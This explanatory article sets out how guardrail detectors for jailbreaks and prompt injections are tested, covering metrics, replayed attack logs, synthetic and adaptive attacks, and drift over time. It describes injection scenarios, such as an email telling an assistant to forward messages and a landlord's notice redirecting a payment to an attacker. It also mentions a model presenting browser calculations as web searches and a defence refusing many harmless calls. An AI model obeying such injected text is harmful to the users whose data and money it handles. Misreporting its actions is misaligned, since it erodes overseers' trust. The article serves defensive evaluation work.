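# Testing guardrail detectors with replayed attacks and synthetic prompt injections

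## What guardrail detectors do and how their tests are scored

A guardrail detector is a classifier that screens a language model's input or output for attacks. It is separate from the model that answers the user, and often much smaller, and it labels each piece of text as an attack or as benign. Companies use detectors because language models, the systems behind chatbots and automated assistants, take instructions in ordinary prose, so anyone who can get text to the model can try to insert their own instructions.

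Attackers keep changing their methods and developers keep changing their detectors, so each new version of a detector needs testing. Testers can replay attacks from earlier logs or have a program write new ones. Either way, the testers choose the attacks, which makes a good score harder to interpret than it seems.

### Where a detector sits

The simplest arrangement puts the detector in a gateway in front of the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors in this position. Each takes a single input and returns either a label or a score that the gateway converts to a label. The gateway blocks inputs labeled as attacks and forwards the rest unchanged. The detector stores nothing between requests and does not process the model's reply.

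Detectors can also check the model's output before the user gets it, or sit around the tools that the model uses. Checks around tools matter for agents, which are language models that call programs such as mail clients or web browsers and read back the results. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, lists NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit with checks on input, output and execution, and LlamaFirewall, which combines a jailbreak detector with a scan of the code an agent writes and a check against the agent's stated goal. In OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, according to its documentation, a language model judges whether each tool call fits the user's request before the agent runs it. For example, a bank transfer would not fit a question about the weather in Tokyo. After the tool returns data, the language model judges whether that data fits the request too.

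A further detection stage sometimes adds little. With ChatGLM3-6B as the main model, the system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) detected 93.1% of jailbreaks at the input and 93.9% overall. A reported detection rate therefore needs to specify the stage it covers.

The main model has its own defence in safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, while a developer can retrain a separate classifier at any time. Developers therefore release new detector versions regularly, and any new version may be unable to do something the old one could. A detector's mistakes are also more serious, because a prompt it wrongly blocks never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes rephrase after the model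 wrongly refuses, as Shire and Kim note.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a detector's failures may correlate with those of the model it monitors, so both defences may fail on the same inputs.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt a user sends to make a model produce content that it learned to refuse in safety training. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it, for instance to override the application developer's instructions, and indirect when it is in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page. NIST notes that a third party carries out indirect attacks and that the user is often the victim. In its Prompt Shields documentation, Microsoft similarly divides attacks into user prompt attacks and document attacks.

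People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Microsoft used to call its shield against user prompt injection "Jailbreak risk detection". HiddenLayer, a security company with its own detector, complains that public test sets mix real injections with requests for toxic or politically slanted text that contain no attack technique. A detector can score well on such a set without recognising any attack techniques.

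The type of attack also changes what a good defence has to do. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, because the user's input is hostile. In an indirect injection, the user's request is legitimate, so a system that drops the user's task to avoid the attacker's has also failed.

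Piet and colleagues split a jailbreak into an exploit and a payload. The exploit is the reusable wording that gets past the safety training, and the payload is the harmful request. Many exploits that circulate online end in a blank where the user inserts a request, so one exploit can carry any number of payloads. A tester who combines one exploit with 100 payloads gets 100 test prompts but tests only one technique. Such prompts belong to a single attack family, a group of attacks that share a technique and differ in wording or in the request.

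### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and runs a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

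| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All prompts | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%. Whoever reviews the alarms opens between ten and eleven harmless prompts for every attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. With π for the share of attacks in the traffic, the general rule is:

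precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Precision and F1 depend on π, but recall and the false-positive rate do not. On a test set that is half attacks, the detector in the example has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. On the traffic in the table, the same detector has an F1 of 0.16.

Published tests tend to use a high share of attacks, which makes detectors look more precise. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own experiments, one detector ranked a random attack above a random benign session 88% of the time (a common summary score called AUROC), but its precision was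 0.076 at an attack rate of 2%. Shire and Kim found the same drop in precision in detectors that read prompts. Their best detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data, but its precision fell from 0.893 with nine benign prompts per attack to 0.070 with 999 per attack, the mix in the table.

OpenAI tested its detector on a set of ordinary size, 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained misaligned actions. The default model reached a recall of 98.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the example above, those rates would still give a precision of only about 9%. One false alarm among the 500 benign conversations is a rate of 0.2%, so the set is too small to show whether the detector could run at 0.1%. OpenAI also reports that a smaller model, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.943 but a recall of zero at a 1% false-positive rate.

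Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared two public detectors on the documents that a model retrieves to answer questions. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M and a classifier from ProtectAI had similar recall, at 90.0% and 88.8%. But Prompt-Guard-86M wrongly flagged 69.0% of the benign material, much of it ordinary how-to text, while ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flagged 7.0%.

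A detector can have a high F1 score and still flag many benign prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) lists a guard model with precision of 97%, recall of 96%, F1 of 96% and a false-positive rate of 31%. Those figures are consistent only if about nine tenths of the test set were attacks, which leaves few benign prompts to produce false positives and lower the precision.

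Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but lets more attacks through, so recall (the share of attacks caught) is comparable between two tests only if their false-positive rates match. *PromptShield* (2025) measured this tradeoff for PromptGuard on its own test data. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 22.8% of injections with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. At 0.99988, it caught 12.8% with a false-positive rate of 1.0%.

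The false-alarm rates also have to come from comparable benign prompts. Shire and Kim gave their best detector harmless prompts about security topics from public corpora, and it flagged about a third of them. These prompts were selected to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not estimate the false-alarm rate in a live service. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because 32% of the full set, which also included prompts Shire and Kim wrote, scored above 0.9, as high as many real attacks.

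### Replay, synthetic attacks and coverage

Replay means running recorded attacks again, unchanged, against a new version of a detector or against another system. After an update, it shows whether the detector now misses attacks it used to catch. Overall recall can hide such a loss. If a retrained detector catches thirty attacks that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught, its recall still goes up. Comparing the two versions attack by attack reveals those ten. Replay doesn't test techniques that nobody has logged, and recorded attacks become less useful with age. HiddenLayer warns that developers train on known attacks, which inflates recall on old datasets.

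Synthetic attacks are written by a program or a language model for testing or training, and can cover attacks the detector has never been shown. NIST argues that a defence has to hold against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and hand-written examples cover only a limited range. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's model, gives that limited coverage as a reason why a model trained on known attacks may not withstand new ones. However, generated attacks can be too uniform. Shire and Kim had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase real attacks to fill out two categories with few examples, and their best detector scored an F1 of 0.997 on template-derived examples against 0.983 on examples from real sources. A detector's score on machine-written attacks may therefore overstate its ability.

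Coverage is the share of a stated list of attack families, or of combinations of attack features, that a test set contains. Detection coverage is the share of the tested families that a detector catches at a stated recall. If a test set has attacks from 30 of 40 listed families, its coverage is 75%. If the detector reaches a recall of 90% on 24 of those 30, its detection coverage is 80%, and its performance on the ten absent families is unknown. Pooled recall can hide a family that the detector misses completely. In Shire and Kim's collection, encoded attacks (instructions disguised by a cipher or an odd alphabet) make up 9% of the injections. A detector that missed all of them and caught everything else would still have a pooled recall of 91%.

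### Static tests, adaptive tests and successful attacks

A replay is a static test because its attacks were fixed before the tester saw the new version. A batch of synthetic attacks is also static if the generator gets no feedback from the detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker may change the attack after seeing how the defence responds, and keep going until something works or the budget runs out. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector, as do Shire and Kim.

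He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on agents built on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with several defences, including detectors. They took the most successful attack of each type against each defence and averaged the results. Static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive ones 41.8%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers used 420 cases for the static figure but only a subset of 40, selected as vulnerable, for the adaptive one. On a second model, the rise was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

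Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts that make the whole system do what the attacker wanted. This differs from the miss rate, the share of malicious inputs that the detector fails to flag, because the model may still refuse or ignore an attack that the detector misses. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports one figure for jailbreaks that pass the guardrail and another for those that get past both the guardrail and the model. The comparison of Meta's and ProtectAI's detectors, however, uses "attack success rate" to mean the miss rate.

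Converting a detector's miss rate into an attack success rate requires an assumption about which attacks it misses. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks and the model would resist 80% of all attacks on its own. If the model resists the missed attacks as readily as any others, the attack success rate is 2%. If the missed attacks all work on the model, the rate is 10%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives some reason to fear the worse case. Its experiments tested live models with injections that detectors had confidently classified as benign, and the detectors had let through most of the attacks that succeeded.

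## How a replay of logged attacks is run and read

Running a replay takes little time or computing power. In a September 2026 tutorial, Red Hat ran two guardrail configurations over the same labelled prompts on a laptop, and the slower one took just under three minutes. Preparing the log and interpreting the result take far longer, and careless work on either can reverse the conclusion.

### What the log has to contain

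Each entry should hold the text exactly as the detector received it and anything else the detector read, such as earlier turns or the developer's instructions. It should also hold the detector's version, its score, the threshold in use at the time and the outcome. A tester needs the score to work out what the detector would have done at a different threshold. Errors count as outcomes too, because a live gateway has to either block a prompt that produces an error or let it through. Red Hat's two runs each hit an error on one prompt.

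The whole input matters because some detectors cut long documents into windows and flag the document if any window scores too high. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the false-alarm chance for a document of N windows as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance for each window. For a 2,000-word document with 402 windows and a p of 1%, this is 98%. A log that kept only the window that triggered the flag would not show this problem.

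The tester should replay the attacks through the old version of the detector before the new one. If the old version doesn't reproduce its logged verdicts, the test setup differs from the live service, perhaps because it lacks the system prompt or splits text differently. The replay should also run the live service's code, because calling the classifier directly would miss bugs in the surrounding infrastructure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on classifiers built for production use, reports that such bugs acted as effective jailbreaks during development.

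### Labels, personal data and copies

Somebody has to confirm which logged alarms were real attacks before a tester replays them. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, 999 of the 1,094 alarms were false. If a tester replays all 1,094 as attacks, a new version of the detector that correctly passes the harmless prompts will seem to have lost most of its recall.

Public collections need this work too. HiddenLayer advises against using a set of 602,000 prompts from a hacking competition because it has no labels, and against a set of 535,000 because many of its benign labels are doubtful. As a rough check on quality, the company gave samples from four collections to three language models and counted refusals. Few refusals can mean either that the attacks are weak or that they work, so a tester who discards every attack that the model answered would lose the most dangerous ones.

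A language model can do the labelling, with some loss of accuracy. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used GPT-5-Nano as the judge in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a method for correcting and monitoring safety classifiers. It agreed with human labels on 91.9% of items in one dataset and 93.0% in the other. An error rate of 7% or 8% is larger than the gap between many detector versions, so people should at least read the entries on which the two versions disagree.

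Logs of real traffic also contain personal data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, after an automatic step had removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with file attachments, and they say their rates mainly represent the remaining conversations. In a log of attacks, such exclusions can remove whole families of attacks, such as injections hidden in attached files.

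Masking also changes the text the detector reads. For example, if an injection tells an email assistant to forward messages to a particular address, replacing that address with an invented one of the same form is safer than using a placeholder in brackets. Scoring the text with the old version of the detector before and after the edit shows whether the edit changed the score.

One exploit combined with many payloads can fill a log with near-copies, and HiddenLayer found frequent repetition in a public collection of 280,000 prompts. A program can find exact copies and very similar wording, but a person usually has to decide whether two differently worded prompts use the same technique. It is better to label prompts that share a technique as a group than to delete the copies, because testers can then count both how often attackers used each technique and how many techniques the test contains.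 Each group should also go entirely into the training data or entirely into the replay, since the new version of the detector may otherwise catch a logged attack only because it trained on a near-copy.

### Setting both versions to the same false-positive rate

Red Hat's benchmark is roughly half benign prompts, so it measures false alarms as well as recall. The simpler of the company's two configurations, a set of text patterns, caught 16.5% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.3% of the benign prompts. The other, a small language model trained as a classifier, caught 82.3% and wrongly blocked 2.3%. The classifier was better on both counts, but more often a new version catches more attacks and also raises more false alarms. The tester then can't tell whether it has improved or just flags prompts more readily.

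To separate the two, the tester runs both versions on the same benign traffic and gives each its own threshold. With 10,000 benign prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, each threshold goes just below that version's hundredth-highest score. The thresholds will usually differ because retraining shifts the scale of the scores. Leaving both versions at a default of 0.5 would bring back the problem. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* concludes from its experiments that F1 at a fixed threshold measures the threshold's position instead of how well the detector works.

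The benign prompts used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to report the false-positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of injection detectors for agents, used one set for both and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a live service has to choose its threshold in advance. The sample also has to be large enough. *PVDetector* (2026) set its thresholds for at most 1% false positives on 100 benign queries. At 95% confidence, one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, while 100 in 10,000 narrows the range to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

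The content of the benign prompts matters as much as their number. PromptGuard's developers reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the 12.8% on *PromptShield*'s data. On the harmless security prompts that Shire and Kim collected, their best detector had a false-positive rate of at least 15.5% at every threshold that kept recall at 50% or more. Thresholds sometimes carry over to new data. The organisers of *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in attacking an email assistant, tuned their defences on a fairly small set that included synthetic emails, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5% for each. On 1,000 real emails from the Enron collection, the individual defences had false-positive rates between 0% and 5.7%.

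Two versions of a detector can still block different users when their false-positive rates are equal. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web agents, several detectors combined had a false-positive rate close to the sum of their separate rates, so they were mostly flagging different benign texts. A new detector version might likewise flag different texts from the old one, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% but now blocking, for example, customers who write in Polish. Comparing the two versions' results on each benign prompt would reveal the change.

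### A paired comparison

Suppose a log holds 1,200 confirmed attacks and both versions run at the same false-positive rate.

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 1,050 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Old version misses | 66 | 54 | 120 |
| Total | 1,116 | 84 | 1,200 |

Recall rises from 90% to 93%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the rise, and it uses only the 96 attacks on which the versions disagree. If neither version were better, those attacks would split about evenly. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

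(66 − 30)² / (66 + 30) = 1,296 / 96 = 13.5

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value of 13.5 or more about twice in 10,000. If the attacks are independent of each other, the new version really is better on this log. But it misses 30 attacks that the old version caught.

How serious this is depends on what the 30 attacks have in common. If they were spread over twenty families, each family would lose only one or two detections. But if they were all the logged attacks from a single family, recall on that family would have dropped from 100% to zero, and anyone who knew the technique could get past the detector with any payload. The overall 93% and the 13.5 would be the same either way, but a table of results by family would show the difference.

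The gains need the same scrutiny. If the 66 newly caught attacks are copies of three templates, they amount to only three distinct gains. Counting each template once leaves 1,137 attacks, assuming all the others are distinct. The old version catches 1,080 of them, or 95.0%, and the new one 1,053, or 92.6%. McNemar's statistic is now (3 − 30)² / 33 = 22.1, and the difference favours the old version. If the 30 losses also come from one family, only three gains and one loss remain, which is far too few for any test.

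So testers have to count groups rather than individual attacks. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Ajar*, which tests the defences that decide whether an agent's tool calls may run. Its 10,471 tests came from only 97 tasks, and a single bad policy could cause errors on many tests of the same task. To calculate margins of error, they drew 97 tasks at random with replacement, recomputed the score, and repeated this 2,000 times. Drawing individual tests would have made the margins too narrow. A tester with a log of attacks can draw attack families in the same way to see how much the difference in recall varies.

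Some disagreements between versions are noise. Many classifiers give the same score to the same text every time, but a defence that uses a language model to reach its verdict may not. The five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on identical input. A detector that repeated 92% would change its verdict on 96 of 1,200 attacks, the same number on which the two versions in the example differ. Those 96 changes would tend to split evenly between gains and losses, so the test statistic of 13.5 would still be meaningful, but some of the 30 losses might vanish on a second run. For a detector of this type, each version needs several runs before anyone investigates individual attacks.

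Results for each attack family are often based on few attacks, so they are imprecise. In *WAInjectBench*, one group had 84 malicious comments, and its measured recall of 61% had a 95% interval from about 50% to 71%. If a detector catches 27 of 30 attacks, the interval runs from about 74% to 97%. A tester who checks 40 families at the usual 5% level should also expect around two apparent changes by chance. A drop from 30 caught to zero is clearly real, but a tester would need more attacks of the same kind to tell whether a drop from 27 to 25 is.

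### Attacks that never reached the log

Most attack logs start from the old detector's alarms. If 2,000 attacks arrive, the old version catches 1,400, and the team logs only those, the log omits the 600 attacks it missed.

| | Attacks | Old version catches | New version catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,372 |
| Outside the log | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 1,772 (88.6%) |

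The replay shows recall falling from 100% to 98%, when it actually rose from 70% to 88.6%. The log contains only attacks that the old version caught, so the old version scores 100% on it whatever its quality, and no successor can score higher. A team that trusted the replay would reject a large improvement.

A log of misses has the opposite bias. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a live guardrail that is updated only after a threat it missed has been confirmed. In the constructed example, replaying only the 600 misses would show recall rising from zero to 67%, but would leave out the 28 attacks that the old version caught and the new version misses.

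Williams and colleagues found some evidence that selected logs can be very misleading, although they studied the behaviour of language models rather than detectors. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that previously made its models misbehave. The researchers used these to predict whether each type of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. Where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions got the direction right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Predictions based on a random sample of ordinary conversations got it right 92% of the time.

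User reports are the easiest way to find attacks that the detector missed, but they overrepresent harm that users can see. Someone whose jailbreak worked has no reason to report it, and the victim of an indirect injection may never notice the attack.

Random audits avoid this bias because reviewers label a random share of the traffic that the detector let through, whatever its score. If they check a tenth of it in the example, they should find about 60 of the 600 missed attacks, and the new version will catch about 40 of those. Each of those 40 represents ten missed attacks, so the estimate is 1,372 + 400 = 1,772, the correct figure. However, random audits can take a lot of labour. In the service with 100 attacks among 100,000 prompts, the detector let through five attacks, so reviewers would have to read nearly 20,000 prompts to find one.

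Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for rare failures, which means sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for it afterwards. A team might review every prompt in a suspicious group and one in 100 of the rest, then count each attack found in that smaller sample as 100. The detector's own score may be a poor guide to which prompts are suspicious, because Sandoval and Topcu found that missed items tend to receive confident "safe" verdicts. They trained small correction models to recognise the mistakes of Llama-Guard-3, Meta's safety classifier. On one dataset, a correction model that saw only the classifier's score found 22% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, while one with access to its internal state found 70%.

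Alarms from other detectors can also point to suspicious prompts. *LLMail-Inject* stacked its defences to study which attack patterns several detectors caught and which only one caught. Reviewers must also sort through false alarms, since the stack flagged 10% of the Enron emails. Detectors can also all miss the same attack, which then stays out of the log.

Counting blocked requests won't reveal such attacks, because the classifier passes them as ordinary traffic. Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor that checks for shifts in the classifier's estimated errors without labels. When they gradually mixed a new category of harmful material into the traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically once the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. In a longer experiment that added new categories one after another,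 two of the later ones set off no alarm. Only an alarm triggered an audit, and labels came only from audits, so nobody could tell whether those two categories had done any harm.

### Where a replay stops being exact

A replay is exact for a classifier that reads single inputs. The attacker finished writing the text before the old detector saw it, so using the new detector instead would not have changed it. Attackers' techniques change from month to month, and attackers would eventually adapt to a new version, but this affects future attacks, not the logged ones.

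An output classifier checks the main model's reply. Logged replies remain usable while the main model stays the same, though they are only samples of what it might produce. A new model will produce different replies. If an input detector blocked the attack, there is no reply to replay.

Conversations are even harder to replay. If the old version stopped a chat at the third message and the new one would let it continue, the log has no fourth message to test. If the new version would have stopped the chat at the second message, the logged third message would never have arrived. Agents add another complication because their tool calls change files, calendars and bank balances, and later steps depend on those changes.

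One way around this is to regenerate what is missing. Williams and colleagues kept each logged conversation up to a user's message, deleted the rest, and had the new model write the next reply. They stopped after one reply because early trials with more turns brought no meaningful improvement. A tester could pass such replies to an output classifier, but the result would be a simulation with its own errors. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2. Across all categories, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model predicted the rates about as well as the simulation did.

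To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with what it had actually done there. This is the same check as replaying the old detector on its own log. The model and the type of conversation were now the same, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, which caused most of the biggest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

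Tools are the hardest part to simulate. An unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was then, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

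In Ajar, Sharma and colleagues test defences without running an agent, so the result doesn't depend on whether an agent would have fallen for the injection. Ajar builds on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that supplies a reference solution for every task, a list of tool calls that completes it. Ajar replays this list and pauses at each step to check whether the defence would allow some other call. In one task, the user wants the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment to 1,200. An injection in the notice tells the agent to send a different standing payment to the attacker. Both calls use the same tool with different arguments, and a good defence allows only the rent change.

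This separation was useful because AgentDojo's standard attack, recorded for earlier models, no longer worked on the researchers' agent even without a defence, so the attack success rate would have been zero for every defence. With Ajar, the defences' results differed. When the same model made the decisions, a defence called CaMeL would have allowed the calls needed for 16 of 609 attacks, and the Auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have allowed those needed for 74 of 581. But CaMeL also refused 41% of the harmless calls that the tasks entitled the agent to make.

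Even when the steps are fixed, a replay has to reproduce the right context. CaMeL needs to know where each value in a call came from, so the researchers had to reconstruct that information. To test Auto mode, they had to instruct the agent to make each call. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when it was in the user's message. A log that didn't record where each piece of text appeared would be useless for testing a defence like this.

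The way repeated calls are counted also affects the score. Ajar's main score is the share of unneeded calls that a defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do. Progent, a defence that tightens its rules as a task proceeds, scored 0.103 when each distinct call counted once. It scored 0.034 when every repetition at every step counted, because the later repetitions met tighter rules. Ajar stays close to the reference solution, so it can't show how a defence behaves once an agent has departed far from that solution.

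### Bounds on the miss rate and an acceptance test

Sometimes a replay finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a replay of 300 attacks finds no misses, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Getting that limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 attacks with no misses.

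The bound applies only to the population that the 300 attacks came from. If they came from the old version's alarms, it covers only the sort of attacks that the old version catches. The bound also requires the attacks to be independent. If the 300 are copies of three templates, n is closer to three, and the bound is 63%. Detecting rare failures takes very large samples. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a simulation of one million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

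A team that uses a replay to decide on an update has to set limits for both recall and false alarms beforehand. Sandoval and Topcu did so with Llama-Guard-3. Before any new type of harm appeared in the traffic, the classifier and their correction model together had a recall of 81.1% and wrongly blocked 1.9% of the safe items. They allowed each figure to worsen by five percentage points, so an update had to keep recall at or above 76.05% and the false-positive rate, which they call over-blocking, at or below 6.92%.

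They then retrained the classifier itself on 480 labelled items from a case where disinformation had entered the traffic, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. Average recall rose by 6.3 points, from 76.3% to 82.5%, but over-blocking also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. On a test set of 2,820 items, four of the five retrained classifiers exceeded the over-blocking ceiling. The researchers left the threshold at its default, so some of the gain in recall may have come only from flagging more items overall.

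If the researchers had relied only on a block of 300 items, four of the five retrained classifiers would have passed and the original would have failed, although it met both limits on the large set. Only 47 of the 300 items were unsafe, so each one changed recall by more than two points, and the original fell two items short. When the researchers added a newly trained correction model to the retrained classifiers, all five passed on the large set, with recall of 79.2% and over-blocking of 3.3%. The original classifier with its own correction model also passed, at 78.4% and 3.3%, so the retraining may not have been necessary.

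## Ten months of jailbreaks replayed in date order

Replaying a log after an update shows whether the update broke anything. A developer deciding how often to retrain also needs to know how fast a detector loses recall without updates. To measure that, a tester takes dated attacks that span many months, trains the detector on the early ones, and runs it on the later ones. Piet and colleagues did this with JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

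### Votes, forum posts and real chats

Privacy rules kept the researchers from testing on a provider's own traffic, so they combined three public sources. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. The site is no longer maintained, but the researchers found 188 archived copies from 2023. They dropped exploits that needed several messages or had no blank for the user's request, leaving 76 exploits.

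The archived copies record votes but not how often each exploit was used, so the researchers simulated use. Each exploit enters the dataset on the day it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). After that, the researchers estimated its daily votes by linear interpolation between archived copies. They drew ten jailbreaks a day, each equally likely to come from a simulated novice or a simulated experienced user. A novice picks an exploit with a probability proportional to its net votes, and an experienced user with a probability proportional to how fast those votes are rising. Suppose three exploits, from oldest to newest, have 100, 60 and 40 votes and are gaining 0, 3 and 9 a day. Novices pick them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and experienced users 0%, 25% and 75%. The newest exploit therefore makes up 47.5% of the day's expected draws, although it has the fewest votes.

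Another 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated posts from Reddit, Discord and two other sites. Its labels were poor. Of 2,674 distinct posts labelled as jailbreaks, the researchers confirmed 938 as universal exploits, which work with any payload. Many of the others were role-plays written for a single purpose.

The benign prompts come from WildChat, a dated log of real chatbot conversations. To find jailbreaks in it, the researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer every prompt. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation classifier had flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that Mistral refused is probably still in the benign set, so flagging it counts as a false positive.

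Nearly every jailbreak has its own harmful request, so a detector can't score well by memorising requests. It can still memorise exploits, because the 3,000 website samples contain about 40 copies of each one on average.

### Why the order matters

Developers often split a dataset at random, with perhaps 80% for training and the rest for testing. An exploit with 40 copies is then practically certain to have some in the training set, and even one with five copies has only a 1 in 3,125 chance of having none there. The detector would train on some copies of an October exploit and score higher for catching the others, though a detector released in March could not have learned from any of them.

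*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, uses the term temporal bias for cases where the training data contains samples later than the test samples. A random split measures how well a detector catches known exploits. Splitting by date instead shows how well the detector would have done in the months after its training data ends.

The dates also have to span enough time for drift, the gradual change in a classifier's inputs, to show up. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), a classifier of encrypted network traffic was trained on the first 70% of a four-week dataset, and its F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.791 over the last six days. The researchers withdrew their claim that the method resists drift because six days are too few to test it.

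Old exploits keep turning up after the cutoff, even in a long dataset. Catching an exploit in November that was already common in March raises the detector's November recall but doesn't show whether it can catch new techniques. Testers can avoid this problem by separately reporting results for exploits first seen after the cutoff.

### A detector left alone for nine months

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months its miss rate, averaged over 28-day windows, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The 5.5% applies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%; at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector missed 2.5% in the last month.

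These percentages come from few prompts. A 28-day window holds about 280 draws from the website and about 80 forum posts, so 5.5% is around 20 missed jailbreaks, which might all be copies of a single exploit. The miss rate also varied between training runs. Over ten runs with different random seeds, it averaged 4.2% for the nine months, give or take two percentage points, but the figure for the last month comes from a single run. The detector's confidence in the hardest jailbreaks also fell gradually over the period, so the decline is credible, though its size is uncertain.

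Meta's PromptGuard caught 86.9% of these jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, far more than it caught of *PromptShield*'s injections.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining every week on human labels would keep the detector current, but people would have to read every prompt. The researchers tried self-training, which needs human labels only at the start:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train the detector on them.
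2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. The researchers add these prompts to the training set and treat the detector's labels as correct.
4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far, and the new version labels the next week.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining each week on human labels.

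A detector that retrains on its own labels can learn new exploits only if they resemble old ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a new exploit shares enough wording with old ones to score 0.7. The detector labels it an attack, and retraining raises its score. A further variation that would have scored 0.4 before the retraining might now score 0.6 and be caught. If that variation had arrived first, the detector would have labelled it benign, and retraining would have made it let later copies through. Self-training therefore works only if attacks change slowly enough that most of each week's attacks are close to something the detector already recognises.

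It also needs a good start. The table gives miss rates at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

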